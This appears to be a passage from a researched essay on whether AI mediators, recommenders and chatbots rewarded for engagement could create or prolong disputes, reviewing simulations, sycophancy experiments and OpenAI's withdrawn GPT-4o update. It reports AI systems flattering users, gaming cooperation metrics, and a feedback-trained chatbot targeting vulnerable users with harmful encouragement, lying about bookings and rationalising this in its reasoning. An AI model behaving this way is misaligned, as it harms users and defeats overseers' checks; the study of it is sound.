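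A private system for disputes over internet domain names is closer to commercial AI mediation. A trademark owner who complains about a domain name chooses the company that handles the dispute and normally pays its fees, and the company picks the arbitrator. Early studies that Klerman and Reilly summarise found that complainants won more often with the two companies that came to dominate the market. A third company, where complainants won less often, left the market within two years. Arbitrators who tended to rule for complainants also received more cases. A later statistical study concluded that efficiency explained the companies' success better than bias, and Klerman and Reilly could not fully reconcile the two sets of findings.

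Competition may also affect how long a settlement lasts. When a large American company goes bankrupt, it can often choose which court hears its case. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argues that Delaware's court attracted such companies by quickly approving whatever plans they proposed. Of those that reorganised there between 1991 and 1996, 54% failed again within five years, compared with 14% of those that used courts outside Delaware and New York. Critics reply that weaker companies may have preferred a quicker court. A mediator's returning cases would be similarly hard to interpret, because a household might come back after a hasty settlement or because its neighbours are unusually difficult.

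### More cases can mean more justice

A court can become busier without creating grievances. The Texas judges may have made weak claims worth bringing, but they did not create the patents that people sued over. The mediator's Sunday message goes further because it produces the complaint itself.

Making it cheaper to bring a case can do a lot of good. Suppose landlords have wrongly kept £300 from each of 100 tenants, and suing costs £400 that a tenant can't recover, so none of them sues. Then an online service offers to decide such cases for £25, and 70 tenants use it. The number of cases rises from zero to 70, but the service didn't create the disputes, because the tenants had already lost their money. Landlords may also become more careful with deposits, and cases may later fall.

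The low fee could also attract tenants who did ruin the carpet. If the service makes few mistakes and such a tenant has a 5% chance of winning, the claim is worth £15 on average, less than the fee. If the service favours tenants and the chance is 30%, the claim is worth £90, and the service would be creating disputes by making bad claims profitable.

An overseer who saw only the number of cases could not tell these two situations apart. Having an independent person decide a sample of the same claims would help. If the service upholds many claims that this person rejects, some of its growth probably comes from its bias. If the two mostly agree, the service may just be reaching people who could not afford justice before.

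### Who pays for the AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit organisation, has offered an AI arbitrator since November 2025. An arbitrator decides a dispute, whereas a mediator helps the parties to agree. In *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the AAA announced the service for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses. It now also handles commercial disputes. The AI summarises and analyses the evidence and drafts a decision, called an award. A human arbitrator then edits the draft and issues the final award.

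Under the *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), the claimant pays $2,500 to file a claim, and a party that makes a counterclaim pays another $2,500. These fees cover both the AAA's charges and the human arbitrator's pay. The AAA refunds the claimant only if the other side declines to use the service. In ordinary cases, the AAA's *Commercial Arbitration Fee Schedule 2025* (2025) bases administrative fees on the size of the claim, and the arbitrator's pay is extra.

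The AAA therefore earns money from each additional claim or counterclaim filed, however the case ends. It gains nothing by dragging a case out or encouraging a party to ask for more money.

Both sides must agree to use the AI, which should discourage the AAA from favouring claimants as the English courts allegedly did. Klerman and Reilly think competition between courts or arbitrators may be beneficial when the parties choose together. This protection is weaker if their contract already requires AAA arbitration. A respondent who refuses the AI then gets the AAA's traditional procedure, so the choice is between two services from the same organisation.

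The AI does not appear to earn any reward for attracting or closing cases. According to the AAA's launch announcement, it was trained on past construction awards and then refined with examples that experts had labelled. *International Arbitration*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, puts the number of awards at more than 1,500 and adds that construction lawyers and arbitrators gave feedback during testing. Neither the announcement nor the rules mention a numerical score for judging the AI's drafts. If the AI learned mainly to write awards like those of human arbitrators, it could copy any bias in them, but the incentive to seek more cases would be the AAA's. The AI could acquire that incentive if the AAA chose between versions of it by how much repeat business they brought in.

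Under the rules, the AI selects the human arbitrator who will review its draft, but the rules do not specify how it chooses. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2025), a fact sheet, suggests that the system could provide more work for arbitrators by increasing "the speed and volume of cases". An arbitrator who wanted that work might hesitate to rewrite a draft if doing so seemed likely to reduce the chance of future appointments.

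Nothing suggests that the AI penalises arbitrators who disagree with it, and the AAA will replace an arbitrator if either party objects. But the parties never see the AI's draft, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed. The AAA could publish how often arbitrators substantially change the drafts, and whether those who do receive fewer cases afterwards.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page advertises cost savings of 35–45% and decisions 20–25% sooner. These are the AAA's own figures, and they don't measure whether the awards are right. If they are accurate, the service could make smaller claims worth pursuing, as the £25 service did for the tenants.

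### Forecasts before anyone files

The Resolution Simulator, a newer service from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), reaches people before they have decided to bring a case. *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* describes it as a separate tool that gives one party a simulated, non-binding decision to help that party assess a dispute or prepare for a settlement. According to the law firm Dechert, the simulator uses the same AI reasoning as the AI arbitrator.

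An accurate forecast could prevent hopeless claims and help the parties settle, but an overly optimistic one could bring in extra fees. Suppose a builder is considering a $20,000 claim that has a 10% chance of succeeding. The claim is worth $2,000 on average, which is less than the $2,500 it costs to file. If the simulator overstates the chance as 30%, the claim appears to be worth $6,000, and the builder files it.

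There is no evidence that the simulator is biased in this way. Unlike the recipient of the Sunday message, the builder also already has a dispute and chooses to consult the simulator. But the AAA would earn more from errors that encourage claims than from errors that discourage them, so the simulator's decisions are worth comparing with the final awards in the same disputes. That comparison would miss people who decided not to file because of the simulator's decision. To include them, the AAA could ask independent arbitrators to decide a sample of all the disputes entered into the simulator.

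## AI matchmakers and planners in simulated social dilemmas

In a simulation, researchers can change how they score an AI, keep everything else the same, and count how many players end up cooperating. They can't rerun the history of the English courts with judges paid differently. Several teams have simulated societies in which an AI decides who deals with whom, or hands out rewards, fines and shared money. These simulations are closer to mediation than a boat race is, because the AI acts on parties who have their own reasons not to cooperate.

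### A recommender that players need only when a partner lets them down

In *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, Carvalho (2022) asked how rewarding a recommender based on how much people use it affects a society. The work is a single-author preprint, and Carvalho calls the simulated society a toy.

Each player is linked to several others and plays a prisoner's dilemma with each of them, either cooperating with all of them or defecting against all of them. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Occasionally, a player compares its total payoff with a neighbour's and may copy the neighbour's strategy, which is more likely the more the neighbour has earned.

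Players can also change partners. A player keeps a link to a cooperator and tries to replace a link to a defector, even if it is a defector itself. The more it earns relative to that partner, the more likely it is to succeed. The recommender picks the new partner. Carvalho counts these changes to measure use of the recommender.

A player whose partners all cooperate doesn't need the recommender. Suppose 60% of players cooperate, nobody changes strategy, and a player keeps asking the recommender for a partner until it gets a cooperator. The player will ask once if the recommender suggests only cooperators, 1.67 times on average (1 ÷ 0.6) if it suggests people at random, and forever if it suggests only defectors.

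Carvalho first tried fixed policies. One always recommended a random defector, another a random cooperator, and a third any player at random. A fourth matched cooperators with cooperators and defectors with defectors. For comparison, players with no recommender chose a random neighbour of the partner they were leaving. Players changed partners most often when the policy recommended defectors and least often when it recommended cooperators.

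A bad recommendation also does lasting damage in this model. A defector surrounded by cooperators earns a lot, so its neighbours tend to copy it and then defect against their own partners. The recommender therefore changes its users, as did the news recommender that Krueger and colleagues simulated.

Matching like with like led to less cooperation than recommending people at random. Carvalho suspects that defectors ended up among themselves, with no cooperators to copy, but did not test this.

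### Training the recommender on use or on cooperation

The fixed policies show that there is an incentive to recommend defectors. To find out what a recommender that learns would do, Carvalho trained recommenders by reinforcement learning in networks of 10, 30, 100 and 500 players. Some were rewarded for the total number of partner changes in a run, and others for the number of cooperators at the end. The society was otherwise the same, so this is the cleanest available comparison between an AI that gains from discontent and one that gains from cooperation.

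With ten players, the best recommenders of both kinds beat every fixed policy on their own score. Carvalho observed that recommenders trained on use seemed to score higher when they recommended more defectors. With 100 players, recommenders trained on use did not beat the best fixed policies, but a recommender trained on ten players and then moved to the larger network beat all of them by a wide margin.

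Recommenders trained to maximize use left few cooperators at the end, except in networks of 30 players. There, the best one left about half the population cooperating, which was high compared with the fixed policies. Carvalho doesn't explain this. A possible explanation is that runs usually finish early, apparently once everyone plays the same way, and the recommender can get no more reward after that. A recommender rewarded for the total number of partner changes in a run would then do best by keeping both cooperators and defectors in the population for as long as possible.

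A separate set of runs with 1,000 players, in which Carvalho let recommenders compete, gives some support for this. Each player had its own recommender and sometimes switched to that of a better-off neighbour. Training recommenders at this size was not feasible, so Carvalho used fixed policies as stand-ins. The stand-in for the recommender trained on cooperation recommended random cooperators, and the stand-in for the one trained on use recommended anybody at random.

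| Recommenders in the society | Cooperators at the end | Changes of partner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 33,934 |
| Stand-in for use only | 6% | 71,487 |
| Stand-in for cooperation only | 52% | 34,542 |
| Both, starting at 90% use and 10% cooperation | 47% | 417,636 |

By far the most changes of partner happened in a society that was about half cooperators. The comparison is only suggestive, because the largest count is hard to reconcile with the limit of 100,000 steps per run that Carvalho gives. If the pattern holds, a matchmaker paid by use would benefit more from people who keep disappointing one another without giving up than from everyone defecting, much as the guarantor in Gambetta's horse market needed some cheating but not too much.

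Without any recommender, these large societies collapsed into defection (first row of the table). A recommender that suggested defectors would have left players worse off along the way, but it could hardly have made the final outcome worse. Carvalho's results are therefore better evidence that an AI rewarded for use will leave a problem unsolved than that it will create one.

Competition favored the cooperative recommender in these runs. When most players had no recommender, the stand-in for a recommender rewarded for use shrank from 10% of players to about 7.5%, while the stand-in for one rewarded for cooperation grew from 10% to 57%. The cooperative stand-in still grew to 56% when the majority used its rival. But a recommender that suggests people at random is a mild opponent, and nobody tested the trained recommenders in competition. Carvalho also thinks a recommender trained under competition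 might learn to "bait and switch", serving players well until most of them depend on it.

Players in this model leave a recommender that makes them poorer, but residents of a housing estate can't leave their mediator if the association has chosen one for everybody.

### A planner that pays players to cooperate

In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018), two simulated players repeatedly play a social dilemma, each adjusting its probability of cooperating by trial and error. Here the AI planner's power is instead to add to or subtract from either player's payoff after each round, and its goal is to maximize the players' total payoff from the game, not counting these adjustments.

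The planner's payments don't change that total directly. They change what the players learn, and the players' later choices change the total. Baumann and colleagues therefore have the planner look one learning step ahead. It works out how each player will adjust its behaviour in response to the payments, and then shifts the payments in whatever direction would make those adjustments raise total welfare the most. With a charge for intervening, the planner maximises

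*V*(θ₁ + Δθ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) − α‖*P*‖

Here θ₁ and θ₂ determine how likely each player is to cooperate, and Δθ₁ and Δθ₂ are the changes the players will make to them in their next learning step. *V* is the players' total payoff from the game. ‖*P*‖ measures the overall size of the planner's expected payments, and α, which was 0.0002 in most experiments, sets how heavily the planner is penalized for them.

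The researchers used three games. In all of them, mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1. They differ in why a player might defect:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting pays more whatever the other player does.
- In Chicken, defecting on a cooperator pays 3.5, but against a defector it is better to give way and get 2.
- In Stag Hunt, a player does best by cooperating if the other does too, and defects only for fear of being let down.

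The table gives the probability that both players cooperate, averaged over ten training runs.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4,000 rounds without a planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| After 4,000 rounds with a planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After 4,000 more rounds with the planner off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner began by rewarding cooperation. Once the players mostly cooperated, rewarding them every round meant giving out a lot in total, and the planner learned to punish defection instead. Since hardly anyone defected, the total rewards and punishments it gave out shrank towards zero.

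A planner with this goal gains nothing from a relapse into defection, because every round of defection lowers its score and restoring cooperation only brings the score back to where it was. The penalty for intervening strengthens this incentive, because the planner's own activity also counts against it. The mediator on the estate has the opposite incentive, because it earns points for its activity.

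Whether the players still needed the planner depended on the game. In Stag Hunt they went on cooperating without it, because neither could gain by defecting on a partner who cooperated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma players could still gain by defecting, and without the threat of punishment they learned to do so again. Results in Chicken fell in between and varied widely from run to run.

Some quarrels between neighbours are like Stag Hunt. Two households may each be willing to sweep a shared stairwell if the other does too, and a mediator can leave once it has got them started. Noise through a thin wall is more like the Prisoner's Dilemma and may need ongoing monitoring. An operator that charges by the month would have a reason to describe every quarrel as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

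After the planner left the Prisoner's Dilemma, players still cooperated slightly more than those who had never had a planner (0.48% against 0.004%), even though the collapse in cooperation may look like dependence. The same is true of the other two games. But these players could not have become dependent in the way people might, because each is a single number that sets how often it cooperates and has no trust or skill to lose.

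The near-perfect results also required a planner that had exact information about how the players learned and what every outcome was worth. When the planner had to estimate these values from play, mutual cooperation fell to 61% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52% in Chicken, and the average payment in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose from 0.77 to 3.31 a round. A planner may therefore intervene heavily just because it is ineffective.

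### Planners tested on people

McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, gave an AI planner much the same power as Carvalho's recommender and tested it with people playing for money. Groups of 16 played 15 rounds. In each round, a player could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents, or keep the money. The planner then recommended that certain pairs form or break a link, and the players could refuse.

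The researchers trained the planner on simulated players whose behaviour they had fitted to data from earlier human groups. They rewarded it for both how much money the players had and the quality of its recommendations. About 70% of people cooperated in the first round. By the last round, cooperation had fallen to 42.8% in groups whose links never changed, 57.0% with random recommendations, and 61.2% with a rule that separated cooperators from defectors. With the trained planner, the rate rose to 77.7%.

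The planner increased cooperation by treating defectors leniently. It moved them to the edge of the network, where each had a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators. Defectors under this planner never earned less on average than cooperators, so people can't have started cooperating simply because it paid better. McKee and colleagues think a sense of fairness or a wish to conform probably played a part.

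To place defectors among cooperators, the planner had to introduce them to each other, and it recommended doing so in 58% of the cases where it could. An overseer who looked only at individual recommendations might have mistaken it for Carvalho's recommender at its worst. But the planner differed in its timing and results. It made more of these introductions early in the game and recommended breaking more of the same links later, and cooperation rose.

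The researchers also wrote a simple rule that approximated the planner's behavior using only each player's last choice and the round number. The rule recommended breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector 4.8% of the time in round 1 and 72.2% of the time in the last round. In 14 new groups, it raised cooperation about as much as the trained planner had. An operator could similarly replace a mediator's opaque neural network with a rule that people can read.

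McKee and colleagues ended their games with the planner still in place, so nobody knows whether the groups would have stayed cooperative without it.

In another experiment, people needed the planner in order to play. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) had an AI share out money from a common pool among four players, who decided how much to return. Returned money grew by 40%, and the game ended if the pool ran dry. The researchers trained the planner to maximise the players' total earnings. It produced about 150% more than the best simple rule they tried, which paid people in proportion to what they had returned.

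That rule had tended to exclude people permanently, since someone who receives nothing has nothing to return. The trained planner also often cut off players who kept too much, but it soon let them back in. Its score gave it a reason to readmit them, because excluded players could not contribute. A mediator rewarded for each reconciliation could also gain from short exclusions, by counting each return as a success.

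In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) extended the idea to simulated networks of 50 players with many small, overlapping pools. When the pools were shared equally, cooperation fell to almost zero. When they were shared in proportion to contributions, cooperation stayed at about 50%, but inequality was severe. A planner trained with the players' average resources as its reward brought cooperation close to 100% in one common type of network and kept inequality fairly low.

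But the planner learned this only with help. When Oin and colleagues trained it from scratch, all eight attempts failed, with cooperation averaging 5%. When it first imitated three hand-written rules and then gradually took over from them, seven in eight attempts succeeded. The failed planners were scored in the same way as the successful ones. So if cooperation collapses under an AI mediator, the association can't conclude that the mediator had an incentive to wreck it, because the mediator may never have learned how to help.

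### What happens to people when a sanction ends

The evidence on whether people become dependent comes from earlier experiments without AI. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006), in *Undermining trust and cooperation*, studied groups facing a social dilemma with a sanction for people who did not cooperate. They argued that a sanction can mislead people about why others cooperate. For example, if my neighbour keeps quiet at night under threat of a fine, I may decide that the fine is the only reason.

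Mulder and colleagues found that people who had experienced a sanction trusted the other members of their group less than people who had never had one. The sanction also undermined cooperation where trust had initially been high. This is the comparison needed to detect dependence, and the result suggests that the danger is greatest where people already got on well. A mediator with the power to fine people might do a good deal of harm on a friendly estate but little on one full of feuds.

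Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009) ran two laboratory experiments on groups that used rewards as well as punishments, and found that cooperation fell significantly when these stopped. Such a fall is weaker evidence by itself because, as *Understanding sustainable cooperation* points out, cooperation in games of this kind usually declines over time anyway. In McKee's groups with fixed links, cooperation fell by more than a third even though there were no sanctions to remove.

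The two experiments also found that a moral appeal raised cooperation as much as rewards and punishments did, and that the cooperation was more likely to last. Sanctions affected cooperation partly through people's trust in one another. These findings are mildly encouraging for an AI mediator that only talks. If it helps a resident see that the neighbour is sorry, it may increase the trust that a fine would reduce. Nobody has tested this with an AI, though, and the resident could equally decide that the neighbour apologised only because the app suggested it.

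Dependence can also make people want to keep the system. In *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system*, Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005) found that once a group had a sanction, its members supported it strongly, whatever feedback they received. Having one also made them more pessimistic about achieving a good result together. The researchers suggest that a sanctioning system creates the need for itself, and that installing one can be irreversible. If the association asked residents whether to renew the mediator's contract, a large majority in favour could mean that the mediator was useful, or that residents no longer believed they could manage without it. Switching the mediator off for some groups would help show which explanation was right.

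### Mediators that follow a published rule

In some recent work, language models are the parties in the dilemma, and the mediator is a fixed rule with no score of its own. *CoopEval*, a benchmark by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (April 2026), compares several arrangements meant to help such models cooperate. The researchers told six models to earn as many points as they could in four social dilemmas. Without any of these arrangements, the five newer models almost always defected, while the oldest, GPT-4o, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

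A mediator in this benchmark publicly commits to how it will play for anyone who hands over their move. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. The mediator cooperates for both players if both hand over their moves, and defects for a player who does so alone. If the other player has handed over their move, I get 2 by doing the same and at most 1 by refusing. If they haven't, handing over my move gets me the same as defecting. Using the mediator therefore never leaves either player worse off than refusing it.

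The models proposed mediators and voted on which to use. On a scale where 0 means everybody defects and 1 means everybody cooperates, the average result rose from 0.07 without help to 0.70 with mediation. Binding contracts, in which players agree to pay one another for particular actions, did slightly better at 0.80. Repeated play against the same opponent raised the result to 0.59, and information about opponents' past behaviour raised it only to between 0.23 and 0.32.

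Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Under mediation and contracts, cooperation rose to almost 100%. Selection did no harm here because it acted on the players and not on the mediator's rule, under which the players' best strategy was to cooperate.

How much language models need a mediator depends on the instructions they get. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on realistic stories about situations such as arms races, each built on a simple game. In stories built on the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the action that was best for the group 75% of the time, though it was among the models that defected in *CoopEval*. Grok 4.1 Fast chose it 2% of the time. Across all the games, models failed to choose the best action for the group in 39% of cases. Mediation helped the most of the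 five interventions it tested.

A rule-based mediator also held up fairly well against sabotage. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulated a market in which 18 language-model agents had to barter for goods they could not make, and could take a partner's goods without delivering their own. Mediation performed best of eight conditions. The researchers then added hostile agents and rewrote those agents' instructions six times to make them more destructive. The worst attack reduced honest traders' gains by 13.3%, and the market never collapsed.

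These mediators cannot manufacture disputes, because they don't learn and receive no reward. But they work because a computer game can carry out their promises exactly. The mediator on the estate can't act in a resident's place, and two neighbours arguing about a dog have no fixed list of options. The more a mediator has to interpret what people say and decide what to suggest, the harder it is to replace with a published rule.

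### A test that would settle more

None of these studies describes an AI mediator that started disputes to settle them. Carvalho's recommender comes closest, but it earned its reward from dissatisfaction and didn't have to reconcile anybody. Ng and Shen also mention Gallego (2026), where language-model agents in social dilemmas found ways to exploit measures of cooperation without making the group any better off. This is specification gaming, which is half of the worry, but the agents faked cooperation and there is no sign that they provoked conflict.

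The planners that could provoke conflict were scored in a way that gave them no incentive to do so. A small change to Baumann and colleagues' simulation could create that incentive. Instead of being rewarded for the players' welfare, the planner would earn one point each time the pair moved from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. It would then earn only one point for establishing lasting cooperation, but could earn many by repeatedly letting the players return to defection and then restoring cooperation. If each cycle took 400 rounds, the planner would earn ten points in 4,000 rounds. If the players spent half of those rounds in mutual defection, their joint payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma would average 4 a round instead of 6.

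The planner might not learn to provoke quarrels and then resolve them if it still looked only one learning step ahead, because the first step towards a quarrel earns no points. Training it on its total points over a whole run, or repeatedly copying the highest-scoring planners, would be more likely to produce this behaviour.

The test would be worth running in two of the games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner would only have to stop intervening, since the players go back to defecting by themselves. In Stag Hunt, where cooperation lasts, it would have to reward them for defecting. If the planner learned to produce conflicts it could then resolve only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it would be letting old disputes return. If it also learned to do this in Stag Hunt, it would be starting new ones as well.

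## Chatbots that advise people on their conflicts

Many people already ask general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude about their quarrels. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of users in a sample of conversations from March and April 2026 wanted personal guidance, and that 12% of those conversations were about relationships. A chatbot giving this advice hears from only one party, and nobody scores it on whether the two make up. But its developer wants users to like its answers and come back, so the chatbot could be rewarded for answers that please the user even if they make the quarrel worse.

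### How often chatbots take the user's side

Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery from an AI "sycophancy". *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied a broad form of it, in which a model affirms what users have done or how they see themselves. A model can do this while contradicting the user, for example by telling someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them.

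Cheng and colleagues gave three sets of messages to 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic and Google, and used a language model to judge whether each reply explicitly endorsed the user's action. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models endorsed it much more often. The paper's summary gives the overall gap as 49% "more often", but this is apparently a difference in percentage points, which would mean the models endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as people did.

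The second set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The third set described harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of those.

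This kind of flattery can be hard to notice. Stanford (2026) gives the example of a user who had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model's reply described this as "unconventional" but attributed it to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

### What flattery did to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues tested how such replies affect people in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. Each read an AI-written reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. Those who read the affirming reply rated themselves 43% to 62% more in the right than those who read the disapproving one, and were 21% to 28% less willing to do things like apologise. These ratings did not differ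 significantly with whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, or whether participants thought a human had written it.

In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. One version of the chatbot flattered users about as much as commercial models did, and the other did not. People who talked to the flattering version felt about 25% more in the right (roughly one point on a seven-point scale) and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship (half a point). These effects are smaller than those for the imaginary dilemmas. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, explain that they deliberately asked about ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, so the results may not apply to a bitter feud.

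Flattery also made people less likely to apologise or admit fault in their letters to the other person in the conflict. Of the participants who had received flattering advice, 50% did so, compared with 75% of the others. One possible reason is that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view.

Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering chatbot. In the live chats they rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions.

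All these results come from what people said or wrote right after a single session. Cheng and colleagues did not check whether anyone apologised in real life, whether quarrels lasted longer, or whether people returned to the chatbot. The "dependence" in the paper's title means trust and a stated willingness to return. That is weaker than the dependence an AI mediator might cause, where people become worse at getting along with each other without it.

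### Why a longer quarrel could pay

Suppose one chatbot gives a resident frank advice about a quarrel with a neighbour, and the resident apologises after two conversations. Another chatbot flatters a second resident, who keeps a similar quarrel going for six. If users give every conversation a thumbs-up, the flattering chatbot gets six and the frank one gets two. A developer that trained on these ratings, or kept the version people used most, would favour flattery. The extra weeks of quarrelling would count as a manufactured dispute, even though the chatbot never suggested a grievance.

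Cheng and colleagues' experiments support the first half of this argument, since people approved of advice that made them less willing to make up. The second half, that the quarrel then lasts longer and leads to more conversations, is an inference. An interview in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) suggests how this could happen. A young man described using the chatbot's agreement to support his position before confronting someone: "ChatGPT agrees, and I feel more confident." If the other person has also consulted a chatbot, both may arrive believing that a neutral judge agrees with them.

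A mediator scored only on settlements has less reason to flatter people during a dispute, because two neighbours who both feel vindicated are harder to reconcile. But flattery could still bring it cases. If a resident mentions a noisy washing machine and the mediator replies that anyone would be furious, the resident may be more likely to complain. The mediator can then become even-handed once it has a case to settle. Asking residents to rate each private chat would give the mediator another reason to flatter them.

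### Flattery compared with what?

Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that affirmed users' actions with one that disapproved of them. They had no group that used a neutral chatbot or went without one, and they explain that people often took supposedly neutral replies as agreement. Without such a group, it is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery. Based on the published percentages, people in the live chats rated how much they were in the right at roughly 4.2 on average with the disapproving chatbot and 5.2 with the affirming one. If people who had not used a chatbot would have averaged 4.9, most of the gap would come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves.

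*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a later study whose researchers include Cheng and Lee, gives some support to this explanation. It reports an experiment in which 1,099 people used either a flattering or a neutral AI to think through conflicts. After one conversation, those who had used the flattering AI did not blame the other person more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. The earlier experiments used different measures, but flattery that strongly hardened people's attitudes would probably have affected these too.

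*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) criticises Cheng and colleagues for not comparing AI advice with no AI, and makes that comparison. Its 1,500 participants made decisions such as how much money to give away or how to invest. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot. About 62% of the considerations that an ordinary chatbot raised favoured the user's leaning. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they talked to the chatbot than if they decided alone. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to push them further apart.

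When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to flatter users more, that share rose to 77% and this convergence almost disappeared. More flattery made the advice worse, as Cheng and colleagues would predict, but the advice still did not drive people further apart than having no advice.

None of these tasks involved a personal quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann think people's choices converged because the chatbot gave them useful information, and perhaps because they knew to discount its flattery. The chatbot had a full description of each decision, but in a quarrel it usually has only one side's account, so it may have less to add. However, the convergence was not significantly weaker in tasks with a moral or social element.

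*Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes a letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University criticises the human judgements that Cheng and colleagues used as a yardstick. Meng points out that people also flatter one another, and that highly rated online comments may not resemble real conversations. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, by Cheng and colleagues, agrees that no single yardstick is perfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and neutral outsiders. Cheng and colleagues chose the judgements of people with no stake in the conflict, and got similar results with paid online workers. For an AI mediator, strangers are a better comparison than close friends, who might well be more flattering, because neither party wants the mediator to behave like the other's friend.

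### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model was also "fueling anger" and "urging impulsive actions", which could be especially harmful in a quarrel.

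OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company's account includes no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

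Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good.

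Removing the thumbs-up reward would therefore not have removed the whole incentive. A company that keeps whichever version users prefer can select for flattery without training on their ratings, just as population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' experiments selected learners that ordinary training would not have produced. OpenAI's trials also record how people use each version. If flattery does prolong quarrels, the extra conversations could count in favour of the flattering version in a long enough trial.

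### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot to win simulated users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to be safe. In each round, the chatbot talked to these users, and another language model decided whether each one would give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the chatbot on these ratings, and they repeated the process until approval stopped rising.

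In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for simulated users who said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or use violence. When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage them. Williams and colleagues then made the test more realistic by having only 2% of users reward encouragement, while the rest gave a thumbs-up for sound advice. Each conversation included background on the user, which described vulnerable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

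The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in the vulnerable users and to give the others appropriate advice, because this earned the most reward. Among 1,000 users, a chatbot that always gives sound advice might please 980, while one that always encourages harm might please 20. To please all 1,000, a chatbot has to tell the two groups apart. It didn't need to be told outright that some users were gullible, since it could learn this from other cues.

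Average scores can easily miss this. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the chatbot gives all of them harmful advice, 98% of its conversations would still look fine. Standard tests may also miss the behaviour, because their questions may not contain the cues that trigger it. When Williams and colleagues ran existing tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as before training.

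Their fixes worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. But in one setting, where the chatbot had learned to lie about having booked a ticket, it learned after this filtering to talk users out of travelling instead, which would be harder to catch.

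Reading the chatbot's reasoning did not reliably expose a bad motive either. When Williams and colleagues let it write its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. An overseer who searches a mediator's reasoning for plans to stir up trouble might likewise find only concern for a resident's feelings.

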